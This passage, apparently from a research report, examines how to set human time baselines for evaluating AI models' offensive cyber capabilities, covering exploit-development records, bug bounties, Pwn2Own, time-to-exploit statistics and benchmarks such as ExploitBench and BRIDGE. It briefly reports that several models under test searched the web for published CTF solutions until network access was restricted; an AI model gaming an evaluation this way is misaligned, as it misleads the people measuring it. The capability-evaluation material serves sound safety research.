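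They also note that this could be wrong because an analyst who gets stuck may put an exploit aside for months or pass it to a colleague, and because researchers in many companies work in pairs or teams. The table shows how much these possibilities matter.

| Assumption about the 22 days | Calculation | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One person, a quarter of each working day | 15.73 × 2 | 31 |
| One person, half of each working day | 15.73 × 4 | 63 |
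| One person, full time | 15.73 × 8 | 126 |
| Two people, full time | 15.73 × 8 × 2 | 252 |
| Two people, ten hours a day including weekends | 22 × 10 × 2 | 440 |

The highest figure is 14 times the lowest, but even the lowest is more than four times 6.8 hours, the longest human time in the Lyptus study. Unless BUSBY's start dates are badly wrong, its typical exploit took more than a working day.

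The full-time assumption is least plausible for the longest projects. It would turn 955 days into almost 5,500 hours, though most of that time was probably waiting. Applying one conversion factor to every exploit would therefore overstate the hours spent on long tasks.

Annual output provides a rough check. Another team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers delivers about four working exploits a year, or 522 working hours per exploit. For someone working full time, a month of searching and 22 days of development would account for only 297 of those hours. The other 225 presumably cover failed searches, exploits that didn't meet a client's requirements, holidays and other work. BUSBY's records list 204 exploits by 21 researchers, whose recorded careers averaged 3.85 years. That is about 2.5 per researcher per year, though the list is incomplete because BUSBY withheld some sensitive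 exploits.

A time horizon measures tasks by the time needed to complete a specified exploit, so 126 hours is closer to the right kind of number than 522. An estimate of the effort needed to keep producing exploits should include the failed searches.

### Bug bounties and the effort of searching

Companies that run bug bounties pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities in their products. Their records usually include the date of each report, its severity and the payment, which some people treat as a rough measure of difficulty. The report date shows when a bounty hunter finished, but the company can't tell when the hunter started.

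Bounty hunters also tend to stop earlier than BUSBY's researchers. According to Ablon and Bogart, many finish once they can trigger the flaw reliably, because the buyer wants information about the vulnerability rather than a full exploit. Even a complete log of a hunter's hours would therefore mostly measure time spent looking for vulnerabilities.

Surveys can show how much time hunters put in. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) reports surveys of 56 and 159 hunters, and interviews with 24. Some hunters spent less than five hours a week looking for bugs, and others more than twenty. Ablon and Bogart cite a Bugcrowd figure that the bounty platform's top hunters submitted an average of 3.75 bugs each in 2016. If those hunters worked five hours a week, they spent about 69 hours per bug, and if they worked twenty, about 277. These averages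 would include time spent on searches that found nothing, so they wouldn't measure how long it took to find a particular bug.

Hunters also choose where to look, and *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* reports that they favour programs where they think they are more likely to find something. Like the Chalmers students, they can move to an easier target when one proves difficult. The vulnerabilities they find may also differ from those attackers use. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) finds a significant difference between reported and exploited vulnerabilities.

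Votipka and colleagues (2018) interviewed hackers and software testers about how they search for vulnerabilities. The paper describes a common process in which people gather information, learn how the program works, look for ways to feed it input, explore its behaviour, recognize a vulnerability and report it. These stages would be useful headings for a work log, but interviews can't reliably measure the hours spent on each.

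Nosco, Marrero and colleagues started from this process in *The Industrial Age of Hacking* and ran an experiment on real software. Two teams of six people from US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, searched for bugs in an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. The teams relied on fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of unusual inputs until the other crashes. A person first has to write a harness, the code that delivers the inputs.

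Each team spent four working days on two difficult programs that OpenWrt runs by default, and four on programs of their choice from about 1,000 others. The two teams did these parts in opposite orders. The researchers then ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each, and counted the distinct bugs found in each run.

| Team and approach | Harnesses | Bugs in the three runs | Person-hours per bug |
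|---|---|---|---|
| A, two fixed programs | 8 | 3, 2, 3 | 72 |
| A, free choice | 42 | 31, 23, 40 | 6 |
| B, two fixed programs | 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 48 |
| B, free choice | 61 | 42, 49, 40 | 4 |

The last column divides each team's 192 person-hours per approach, assuming eight-hour days, by the average number of bugs. The same people needed roughly eleven times as long per bug when they couldn't choose the target. Nosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two fixed programs required more skill than the average alternative, and consider access to easier targets a realistic advantage of searching widely. An evaluator who assigns a model a specific target can't use hours from people who chose their own targets as a baseline.

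The figures are also limited as baselines because many participants were fairly inexperienced, the bugs are crashes that may not be exploitable, and the person-hours exclude machine time. But the experiment shows that researchers can measure search effort on real software under controlled conditions.

Williams (2020) reports that manual penetration testers of electronic health record systems found 0.40 vulnerabilities an hour in OpenEMR, or one every two and a half hours, and none in Tolven eCHR. The hours they spent on Tolven give a lower limit on the time needed to find a vulnerability there, just as the hours of a METR contractor who gave up give a lower limit on the time needed to finish the task.

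### What kernelCTF and Pwn2Own record

Some competitions require exploits for real, current software, so contestants do most of the work before the demonstration. Google (2023) introduced one such competition, kernelCTF, to reward exploits for the latest stable version of the Linux kernel. Under the rules, a participant runs the exploit on a target machine, captures a flag, and submits the flag with a checksum of the exploit file. The participant then has seven days to report the vulnerability to the kernel's developers.

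All of these dates mark the end of the work. They are somewhat informative for vulnerabilities that already have a public fix, because participants can study the fix to learn what was wrong. If someone starts from the fix and captures the flag nine days later, the elapsed time is at most nine days. But the records don't show whether the participant already knew about the bug.

The person who writes an exploit needn't have found the vulnerability. Google (2022) reports that kernelCTF's predecessor received nine submissions in three months and paid out over $175,000. Syzkaller, an automated fuzzer, had been the first to find all three of the bugs Google had made public by then. This makes the submissions useful for evaluators who want to test exploitation separately from finding vulnerabilities. Google publishes details of the vulnerabilities, and in 2023 it said it would ask participants to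 publish their code. An evaluator could restore the same kernel version and time specialists as they write the exploit, as long as neither the specialists nor the model had already seen the solution.

Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative, is the best-known contest of this type. Contestants attack fully updated products on stage in minutes, using exploits they prepared earlier. *Prepping for Pwn2Own 2022*, by a Ledger security team that tried to enter, criticizes press reports for describing a device as hacked "in a few seconds" when the research and exploit development often take weeks or months.

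Contestants' own accounts give parts of the preparation time. In doar-e's *Competing in Pwn2Own ICS 2022 Miami* (2023), one contestant describes spending a week or two trying things out before choosing a target. STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) describes an escape from a virtual machine to its host computer. The team spent three weeks on a different approach that didn't work. An estimate of the task's length based on the finished exploit would probably leave out those three weeks.

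The official results of the 2023 Vancouver event list 27 zero-days, over $1 million in prizes and six people on the winning team (Zero Day Initiative, 2023). They don't show how long the team prepared or how many of the six worked on each exploit.

Other exploits are never shown at the contest. Chauchefoin reports in *Sonar @ Pwn2Own Toronto 2022* that a last-minute Netgear update invalidated three of the team's exploits. Ledger's team didn't compete, partly because manufacturers had fixed some of the vulnerabilities it had found a few days before the event. Halbronn, Plaskett and colleagues write in *How to Win $$$ at a Hacking Contest* that the rules limit contestants to one chain of bugs per category, so a spare exploit may also never be shown. A survival analysis should count an exploit as finished on the day it first worked, even if an update later kept it out of the contest.

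The time between the contest's announcement and the event isn't a reliable upper limit on how long contestants worked, because they could already have had a suitable vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart list saving a vulnerability for a contest as one reason researchers might keep a discovery secret, though people in the field disagree about whether this happens. Organizers could solve much of the problem by asking entrants to log their hours, including those spent on failed approaches.

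### Why time-to-exploit can be negative

Google-owned Mandiant measures time-to-exploit from the release of a patch to the first observed exploitation, so it is not a direct measure of how long an expert takes to develop an exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average for 2018 as 63 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the latest average at an estimated −7 days, meaning attackers often exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists. The metrics in that report come from Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025 (Mandiant, 2026).

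No task can take −7 days. METR's formula would need the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value. The number is negative because the patch date has no fixed relation to when the attacker started work. If D is the elapsed development time, H is how long the attacker holds the finished exploit, O is how long its use goes unobserved, and L is how many days before the patch the work began, then

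time-to-exploit = D + H + O − L

The same 22-day development time can give very different results:

| Invented case | D | H | O | L | Time-to-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker starts when the patch comes out | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 days |
| Attacker starts 29 days before the patch | 22 | 0 | 0 | 29 | −7 days |
| Same start, but holds the exploit for 10 days | 22 | 10 | 0 | 29 | 3 days |
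| Same start, but nobody notices for 60 days | 22 | 0 | 60 | 29 | 53 days |

The average can also fall without anyone developing exploits faster. Suppose attackers first exploit some vulnerabilities 40 days before the patch and others 20 days after it. If the first group grows from 20% to 50% of the total, the average falls from 8 days to −10. Kutscher reports that zero-day use has been rising, so this kind of shift probably explains part of the decline.

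Time-to-exploit data also depend on which vulnerabilities attackers choose, because a vulnerability that nobody exploits has no time-to-exploit. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that 0.8% of disclosed vulnerabilities had confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The rest include some that would be very hard to exploit and others that attackers had no reason to exploit.

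Rapid7 also tracks how long a vulnerability takes to enter the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. These figures are positive while Mandiant's is negative because the two companies measure different events, and a vulnerability can enter the catalogue well after the first attack. The mean is much higher than the median because a few late entries can strongly affect an average.

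Automation and preparation can shorten elapsed times without making the underlying work quicker. Kutscher gives an example from a later stage of an attack, when criminals who have broken into a network often hand over their access to another group. The median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The second group still had to write those tools, but did so before the measurement started.

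Unreported attacks have the opposite effect, because the first use investigators observe may be much later than the real one. Kutscher notes that some intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Organizations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so evidence of how and when an attack began may no longer exist when investigators arrive.

Time-to-exploit also counts only the first attack on each vulnerability. Help Net Security describes a Microsoft SharePoint flaw that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards. The measure omits the later groups' times, although an evaluator might learn more from them about how long it takes to build an exploit from a patch. Those times would be upper limits on the elapsed time of development, and only if the groups started with the patch and didn't copy someone else's exploit.

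## Measuring difficulty without human hours

Records of attacks and exploit development give dates more often than hours worked, and hiring specialists for long tasks is expensive. Some researchers therefore measure difficulty in other ways or rely less on human times.

### The case against the human clock

A task that takes a person a long time isn't necessarily hard for a model. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews tests of models on CTF challenges and finds strong results in text-heavy categories such as cryptography and forensics, but weaker ones in exploiting programs and reverse engineering obfuscated code. A cryptography puzzle and a memory exploit that each take a person an hour could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Experts can also misjudge what a model can do. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026)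 describe a model carrying out an attack that Lee and the original exploit's author had rejected as too complex to execute reliably.

Human times are also scarcest for long tasks, where evaluators most need them. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few timed attempts at those. *BRIDGE* argues that human studies can't keep up with the release of new benchmarks.

Human hours also don't measure harm. A defender needs to know whether a model can take control of a browser or only crash it, and the answer doesn't depend on how long a person would need.

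Human times may add little to comparisons between models. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from METR's data and plotted it without converting it to hours. After rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). Their statistical model used human times to help estimate how hard each task was, but a version that used them only after estimating difficulty performed nearly as well.

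### Dollar values

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) includes 40 vulnerabilities from 25 real software projects, with bounties from $10 to $30,485. Each vulnerability is the basis for three tasks. In Detect, the model has to find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it. In Exploit, the model is given the details of the vulnerability and has to exploit it. In Patch, the model has to fix it.

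A model earns the bounty for each vulnerability it detects or patches. The most successful agent at Detect, which used OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 5 of the 40 tasks with up to three attempts at each, earning a total of $3,720 in bounties.

Dollar totals are easy to understand, but a few large awards can dominate them. The largest bounty is more than three times the $9,700 that all eight agents together earned on Detect. An agent using o4-mini completed 36 of the 40 Patch tasks and earned $14,422, less than half the largest bounty.

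A bounty isn't a direct measure of difficulty, because it also depends on how serious the flaw is and how much the company can pay. Bounty programmes pay people to report and fix flaws, but they don't set a price for exploiting them, which is the most relevant task for offensive security. Zhang and colleagues consider the harm from exploitation harder to quantify.

BountyBench also varies difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on dollars. It gives agents one of four amounts of information about a vulnerability: none, its general type, the type and the title of the bounty report, or the full report. Telling agents the type raised their combined Detect earnings from $9,700 to $18,705. Because the vulnerability stays the same and only the amount of searching changes, an evaluator can rank the four versions by difficulty without timing anyone. The method doesn't help to rank tasks based on different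 vulnerabilities.

### Steps towards a full exploit

The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* points out that pass-or-fail flags make progress hard to measure. Lee and Brumley instead divide exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers. They tested models on 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The models received the fix for each bug, so the test measures the ability to exploit vulnerabilities rather than the ability to find them.

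The table covers four of the nine models and shows how many bugs each took to each stage in at least one of three runs. Anthropic had not publicly released Mythos Preview at the time.

| Tier | What the model must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the vulnerable code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | Trigger the bug, for example by causing a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
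| 3 | Gain control over objects or memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | Read, change or locate memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Run code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 would look fairly close to Mythos Preview on a benchmark that counted crashes as success, but it would score zero, the same as Haiku 4.5, on one that counted only full exploits.

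Software checks every step. For example, to test whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox, the grading program stores a random number there, and the model's code must retrieve it. The code has to succeed in three rounds with different memory layouts, and 429 submissions failed this requirement because they relied on fixed memory addresses.

The tiers put the stages in order but don't show how far apart they are. When Mythos Preview reached a tier, it needed an average of 63 turns to get to tier 5, 139 to tier 3 and 206 to tier 2, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool call. These averages, which Lee and Brumley report, don't support their claim that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last.

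Other evaluators have already simplified the scale. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or above. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) plots a single success rate for each model, which doesn't show where the failed runs stopped.

### Skill tiers

AISI also sorts its tasks by the skill and experience a person would need. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks in four tiers.

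| Tier | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

Tiers can show how rare a skill is, which hours can't. An exploit that is beyond most penetration testers belongs in the expert tier, even if it takes a specialist only two hours. Tiers also make progress easy to describe. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models' success rate on apprentice tasks at under 9% in late 2023 and 50% about two years later.

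The boundaries are judgement calls, though, and AISI has described them inconsistently. The *Trends Report* defines apprentice level as less than one year of experience, rather than one to three. Years of experience are also a rough guide to skill, since a veteran web tester may never have exploited a compiled program. And because there are only eight expert tasks, each one can change the expert success rate by up to 12.5 percentage points.

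AISI's main finding in the 70-task comparison was that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. This finding doesn't depend on the tiers. Evaluators can measure this kind of gap, in months between release dates, on any fixed set of tasks that doesn't become too easy.

Difficulty tiers for single tasks are less suitable for whole attacks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes scoring the difficulty of a complete scenario, because sustaining an intrusion requires different capabilities from solving isolated tasks.

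### Difficulty inferred from models' results

METR uses human time to set a task's difficulty. *BRIDGE* works in the other direction, by estimating difficulty from which models succeed and then converting it to human time. It gives the chance that a model completes a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The researchers estimated all three from a table of successes and failures on METR's tasks, *Cybench* and three other benchmarks. The table had results for 51% of the possible pairs of models and tasks.

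The researchers tried a simpler method, using the share of models that solve each task, but it made *Cybench* tasks look much too short. Mostly recent models had attempted *Cybench*, whereas METR's data go back to GPT-2. A task that half of a strong group solves is harder than one that half of a mixed group solves, and the formula accounts for this.

The resulting difficulties have no natural unit. Adding 5 to every θ and every b would leave all the probabilities unchanged, as *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes for a simpler version of the model. *BRIDGE* therefore uses METR's 170 tasks with known human times, h, to fit a straight line:

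ln h = c + d · b

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. If a one-hour task has a difficulty of 1, a task with a difficulty of 3 should take about 5.1 hours (2.26²).

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's human times. The figure is probably this high partly because METR's tasks range from single steps on a computer to a day of research. The relationship is much weaker within HCAST alone, as chelsea's analysis showed.

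The researchers tested their predicted times on *Cybench* by comparing them with first solve times, leaving out tasks that none of the nine models solved. The predictions had an R² of 0.45, and 92.3% were between half and twice the first solve time.

The second figure is less impressive if the times were close together. If every first solve took between 10 and 40 minutes, guessing 20 minutes for every task would always be within a factor of two. An R² of only 0.45 with such small errors suggests the range was fairly narrow. Leaving out unsolved tasks probably removed many of the longest ones.

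The close match between the predictions and first solve times is also odd, because *BRIDGE* takes its hours from METR's contractors, who should usually be slower than the fastest of hundreds of teams. One possible explanation is that models are better at CTF challenges than at METR tasks that take humans equally long, which would make the predicted times too short and roughly cancel the difference in speed.

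**Asking language models directly.** *BRIDGE* also gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 the task descriptions and some reference points, and asked how long a human expert would take. The models ranked the *Cybench* tasks in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently longer than the first solve times. The paper counts this difference as error, but some of the estimates may be better baselines for an ordinary expert than the first solve times.

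*BRIDGE* assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't true for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. If a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task are equally hard for models, their results can't distinguish the two, and the predicted time could be wrong by a factor of up to 15.

The method also can't measure the difficulty of tasks that every model fails. Raising b always makes those failures more probable, so the results set no upper limit on difficulty, and any finite estimate depends on the researchers' starting assumptions. Better models reduce this problem but don't remove it. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted a similar model to 250 security tasks and 11 recent agents. The fitted model predicted that even the strongest agent would fail 66 of the tasks more than half the time, and some tasks had no successes.

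Finally, *BRIDGE* has little data connecting METR's tasks to *Cybench*. Only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, has results on both. The other links are mainly through SWE-bench, a set of software bugs, so the method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at both programming and hacking. If the models that attempted *Cybench* were all one unit better at hacking than at programming, every predicted *Cybench* time would be too short by a factor of 2.26. The researchers deleted half of their results at random and got nearly the same difficulty rankings, but this doesn't test whether the two abilities differ.

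*BRIDGE* also finds that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, and presents this as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent, because *BRIDGE* uses METR's human times to set its scale.

### Whether the alternatives avoid human judgement

Supporters of human hours can reply that every alternative either reintroduces human judgement or gives up comparison across task sets. Companies decide what a bug is worth, someone has to judge which skill tier a task belongs in, and *BRIDGE* needs METR's human times to give an answer in hours. ExploitBench checks results automatically, but people chose its tiers, and some of its steps exist only in V8. Percentages on their own are even less informative. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for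 the top US models. These scores rank the models but don't show how hard a task each can complete.

Measuring difficulty in human hours also requires judgement, because AISI and METR both rely partly on expert estimates and have to decide whose time counts. It is more useful to compare measures by how easily other people can check the results. Lee and Brumley have published their code, so anyone can rerun an exploit and see which steps it completes, but outsiders can't do this with METR's private tasks.

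If enough of the same models have attempted two task sets, their results can show, without any human times, that a task in one set is harder for models than a task in the other. The units of difficulty would mean little to an outsider, and the comparison would still assume that the same ability matters in both sets.

Some decisions don't require a comparison with human hours. If a model can take over an up-to-date browser, its developers have to respond, whether the exploit would have taken a specialist 20 hours or 200.

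Alternatives to human time baselines can also take a lot of work to build, which weakens the argument that they save effort. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a system or task to BountyBench can take tens of hours of manual work. The alternatives can also become too easy, as AISI's hardest cyber range already has.

Evaluators could also combine the approaches by having a few browser specialists attempt some of the ExploitBench bugs and log when they reach each tier. The tiers would then have human times as well as clear effects. A model that stopped at tier 3 would get credit for the hours of skilled work a specialist needs to reach that tier, instead of counting as a failure on the whole task.

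## Whether the standard should be an elite team or an ordinary professional

Evaluators have taken human times from both champion CTF players and working professionals, and the two groups may need very different amounts of time for the same exploit. If elite teams were ten times as fast as ordinary professionals on every task, a one-hour horizon measured against professionals would be six minutes measured against elite teams.

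The choice of standard matters to anyone who sets a safety threshold in hours. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model's horizon reaches one working day. If horizons double every five months, switching from ordinary times to elite times would delay the safeguards by about 17 months.

### The case for each standard

Elite times are suitable for estimating what AI adds to a capable state. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, uses RAND's categories of attackers. A standard operation by a leading state agency has about 100 people and up to $10 million, while a top-priority operation has about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. An agency like this already employs elite hackers, so a model helps it by saving their time. If its staff can do a task in six minutes, a model that does it for them saves six minutes, even if an ordinary tester would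 need an hour.

Elite times may also better reflect the work a task requires, because top competitors presumably spend less time than METR's contractors did reminding themselves how to do things.

Times from ordinary professionals are better for measuring the labour a model could replace. A company that buys a penetration test pays for the hours of a consultancy's staff, who are rarely world champions. These times also make hacking easier to compare with software engineering, because METR timed ordinary professionals too. AISI compares its cyber results with METR's software results and describes software engineering as a related but broader skill. The two time horizons are comparable only if the people timed were similarly skilled in their own fields.

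Ordinary professionals vary widely. Among the ten whom Lin and colleagues tested, the most successful found over four times as many flaws as the least successful. Neither standard describes novices, who may never finish a hard task. The important question for novices is what a model enables them to do, which a ratio of working times can't measure.

### Six minutes and one hour in spring 2025

Between March and July 2025, three groups published time horizons for the best models of the day. METR found a horizon of about an hour on software tasks. Two later studies of hacking got very different results, though both used competition data.

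Peters found a horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. Peters ran nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Of these tasks, 462 came from benchmarks whose human times were all ten minutes or less. Only the 40 *Cybench* tasks had times from real competitions, and nearly all of those were first solve times.

Peters, a software engineer, estimated the other times. Peters did some of the shortest terminal tasks by hand and used them as reference points. For the two other CTF benchmarks, Peters made the estimates with help from the model Claude Opus 4, using *Cybench* tasks as reference points. The speed of elite teams therefore influenced the human times of 190 tasks, not just 40. Peters had hoped to collect submission times from old contest websites, but most of the pages were missing or inaccessible.

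Peters suggested two reasons why the horizon was only a tenth of METR's. The first-solve times came from elite teams, who were probably much faster than METR's contractors. Hacking may also be harder for models than programming that takes a person equally long, because a failed exploit often gives little feedback and one wrong step can ruin the chain. On LessWrong, Peters (2025) agreed with a commenter that relying on the fastest team's time could explain a significant part of the gap, because first solves were the main anchor for the other CTF estimates.

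The other study, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), came from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities. Petrov and Volkov ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse 2025, a five-day Hack The Box contest with 62 challenges. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. Two AI teams entered four agents. The best agent, CAI from Alias Robotics, solved 20 challenges and came 859th.

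Petrov and Volkov measured human time as the median time from opening a challenge to submitting its flag. They applied METR's method and got a horizon of about one hour. Model progress can't explain why this is longer than Peters's result, because the contest took place in March 2025, before Peters's best three models came out between April and June.

### The median participant or the top 1%

In the text, Petrov and Volkov describe their result as about an hour of effort from a median CTF participant, but the caption of the graph showing it refers to the top 1% of human teams. The most likely explanation is that they took the median time among the top 1%, not among all participants. The top 1% would be about 80 teams if all registered teams are counted, or 40 if only those that solved anything are counted.

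The difference affects how much of the tenfold gap the human times could explain. If solve times are log-normal with a moderate spread (s = 1), the fastest of 4,000 teams would take about 36% as long as the median team among the fastest 1%, but less than 3% as long as the median of all teams. Comparing first solves with the top 1% might therefore explain only a factor of three if the caption is right, whereas the human times could explain more than the whole gap if the text is right. These figures are rough, partly because a team's place on the leaderboard doesn't determine its speed on each challenge.

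Petrov and Volkov also recalculated the horizon, counting different percentages of the top teams as experts. They report that the estimates stayed at a similar order of magnitude, which might suggest that the choice of humans hardly matters.

Similar horizon estimates for the top 1% and the top 50% of teams do not show that the choice of standard matters little. Estimates of a similar order of magnitude can still differ severalfold, and a team contributes a time only for the challenges it solves. On a hard challenge, nearly all the solvers may be strong teams, in which case widening the group adds few times and the horizons stay similar even if most ordinary teams would have needed days.

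### Agents, tool limits and tasks

The two studies also differed in ways unrelated to the humans. At Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two challenges, while CAI solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. A horizon based only on Palisade's agents would have been much shorter, even with the same human times.

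Agent design also affects results on InterCode-CTF, a set of beginner challenges and one of the benchmarks in Peters's study, which used a general-purpose agent. Petrov and Volkov report that the success rate on it rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work on the agent. That much work isn't always necessary, though. In Palisade's earlier contest between AI agents and people, one entrant spent 17 hours on agent design and solved 19 of 20 challenges, as many as CAI, whose developers had spent about 500 hours.

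Peters also gave each model only one attempt per task, with at most 15 tool calls on InterCode-CTF and 25 on the other two CTF benchmarks. A model that ran out of calls failed the task, and it isn't clear how many of those runs would have succeeded with more. The gain from a larger token budget in the Lyptus study shows that limits can matter a lot, but researchers can't use it to correct Peters's result because a cap on tool calls is a different restriction.

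Peters had few tasks longer than ten minutes, so a handful of lucky or unlucky runs could shift a strong model's time horizon. Peters thinks this is why o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3.

The models' prior exposure to the tasks should have made Peters's horizon longer. Peters considers it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data, whereas the Cyber Apocalypse challenges were new. Several models also searched the web for published solutions before Peters restricted their network access. If Peters's tasks had also been new, the gap between the two studies might have been even larger.

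### *Cybench* under two clocks

The Lyptus study, which grew out of Peters's note, assigned different human times to the same five benchmarks. The table compares the times in the note with those in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the study's unsigned summary.

| Benchmark | Tasks in Peters's note | Peters's human times | Lyptus human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1–30 sec | 5 sec–5.6 min |
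| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 sec–4 min | 9.5 sec–18 min |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 sec–10 min | 4.5–41 min |
| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 min–6 h | 35 min–6.8 h |
| *Cybench* | 40 | 2 min–25 h | 37 min–6.3 h |

The shortest time rose in every benchmark, by a factor of 2 to 27, and the longest rose in all but *Cybench*, where it fell by three quarters. The Lyptus column needs to be checked against the study's own data, because Clark and The Decoder give the overall horizons but not the range for each benchmark.

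The two sets of tasks also differ. Peters used 552 tasks from these five benchmarks, and Lyptus used 291 from the same five and two more, so Lyptus left out at least 261 of Peters's tasks. If it dropped the easiest and hardest *Cybench* tasks, the range would have narrowed even if the remaining times stayed the same.

At least one other long task is a problem. Peters describes a *Cybench* challenge in which the attacker tricks a key-storage program into granting administrator access. He gives its first solve time as about 7.5 hours, while the longest Lyptus time is 6.3 hours. Either Lyptus left this challenge out, or its estimate for a professional is shorter than the time the fastest team took. A shorter estimate could still be reasonable, since the team may have slept or worked on other challenges during that time.

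A rough calculation shows how much the change of clock could matter. Suppose Lyptus kept the shortest and longest *Cybench* tasks, and that the two sets of times fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Then, in minutes,

Lyptus time = 37.4 · (first solve time / 2)^0.35

| First solve time | Matching Lyptus time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 37 min | 19 |
| 6 min | 55 min | 9 |
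| 1 h | 2 h | 2 |
| 3 h | 3 h | 1 |
| 24 h 54 min | 6.3 h | 0.25 |

By this conversion, Peters's six-minute horizon becomes 55 minutes, which would close almost the whole gap with Palisade and METR.

The match is less convincing than it looks because the conversion applies to *Cybench*, while most of Peters's tasks came from other benchmarks and had estimated times. The conversion also depends heavily on the implausible 37-minute figure for the easiest task. If Lyptus dropped the quickest tasks and its shortest remaining task had a first solve time of ten minutes, six minutes would convert to about 30 minutes instead of 55. The human times would then explain a factor of five, and the remaining factor of two could easily come from the agent or the tool limits.

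Researchers could replace this calculation with a direct test, since Peters has published the results of every run and Lyptus has published its data. They could match the tasks, keep Peters's successes and failures, and refit the curves with Lyptus's human times. Any change in the horizons would come from the human times alone. Both studies also tested o3, so rerunning it on the matched tasks with more tool calls would show how much the limits had mattered.

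### Familiarity is not the same as skill

Elite competitors have more practice at contest problems than ordinary professionals, as well as more talent. Some of the top human teams in Palisade's earlier contest kept pace with the AI agents, and told Petrov and Volkov that they were fast because they already knew the standard techniques for such problems. Someone who competes often may recognize a type of puzzle immediately and have code for it saved from an earlier contest, while a good penetration tester who never competes might have to work out the method from scratch.

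Familiarity alone can have a very large effect. Contractors in METR's experiment took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a difference comparable to the gap between Peters's horizon and Palisade's, and maintainers could be that much faster without being better programmers.

An evaluator should specify the human experts' familiarity with the target separately from their skill. A state agency preparing an attack may study its target for months, so a fair comparison would use elite experts who know the target well. A criminal who tries a different company every day knows little about each one. A model that starts with only a short task description is closer to the criminal's position, unless its operators give it notes from earlier attacks.

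Models' results fit the contractors' times better, which supports using people who are new to the target when the aim is to predict whether a model will succeed. But METR's experiment involved software maintenance, so a similar one with penetration testers would be worthwhile.

### Turning a team's time into one person's

The elite standard usually comes from teams, while METR's horizon refers to one person. Suppose a five-person team solves a challenge two hours after opening it. The table gives some possible explanations, assuming each approach takes two hours to test.

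| What the team did | Person-hours | Time for one member alone |
|---|---|---|
| One person solved it while four worked on other challenges | 2 | 2 h |
| Two people worked side by side, and the second added little | 4 | About 2 h |
| Five people each tested a different approach, and one worked | 10 | 6 h on average |
| Five people divided a long search equally | 10 | 10 h |
| A reverse engineer worked for an hour, then a cryptographer for an hour | 2 | Over 2 h, perhaps never |

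The six-hour figure assumes that a lone solver would test the five approaches in random order and, on average, find the right one on the third try. Person-hours range from 2 to 10, but one person working alone can take much longer than the team's total. In the last case, the reverse engineer might need a week to learn enough cryptography. Multiplying every team's time by five would be wrong in most of these cases.

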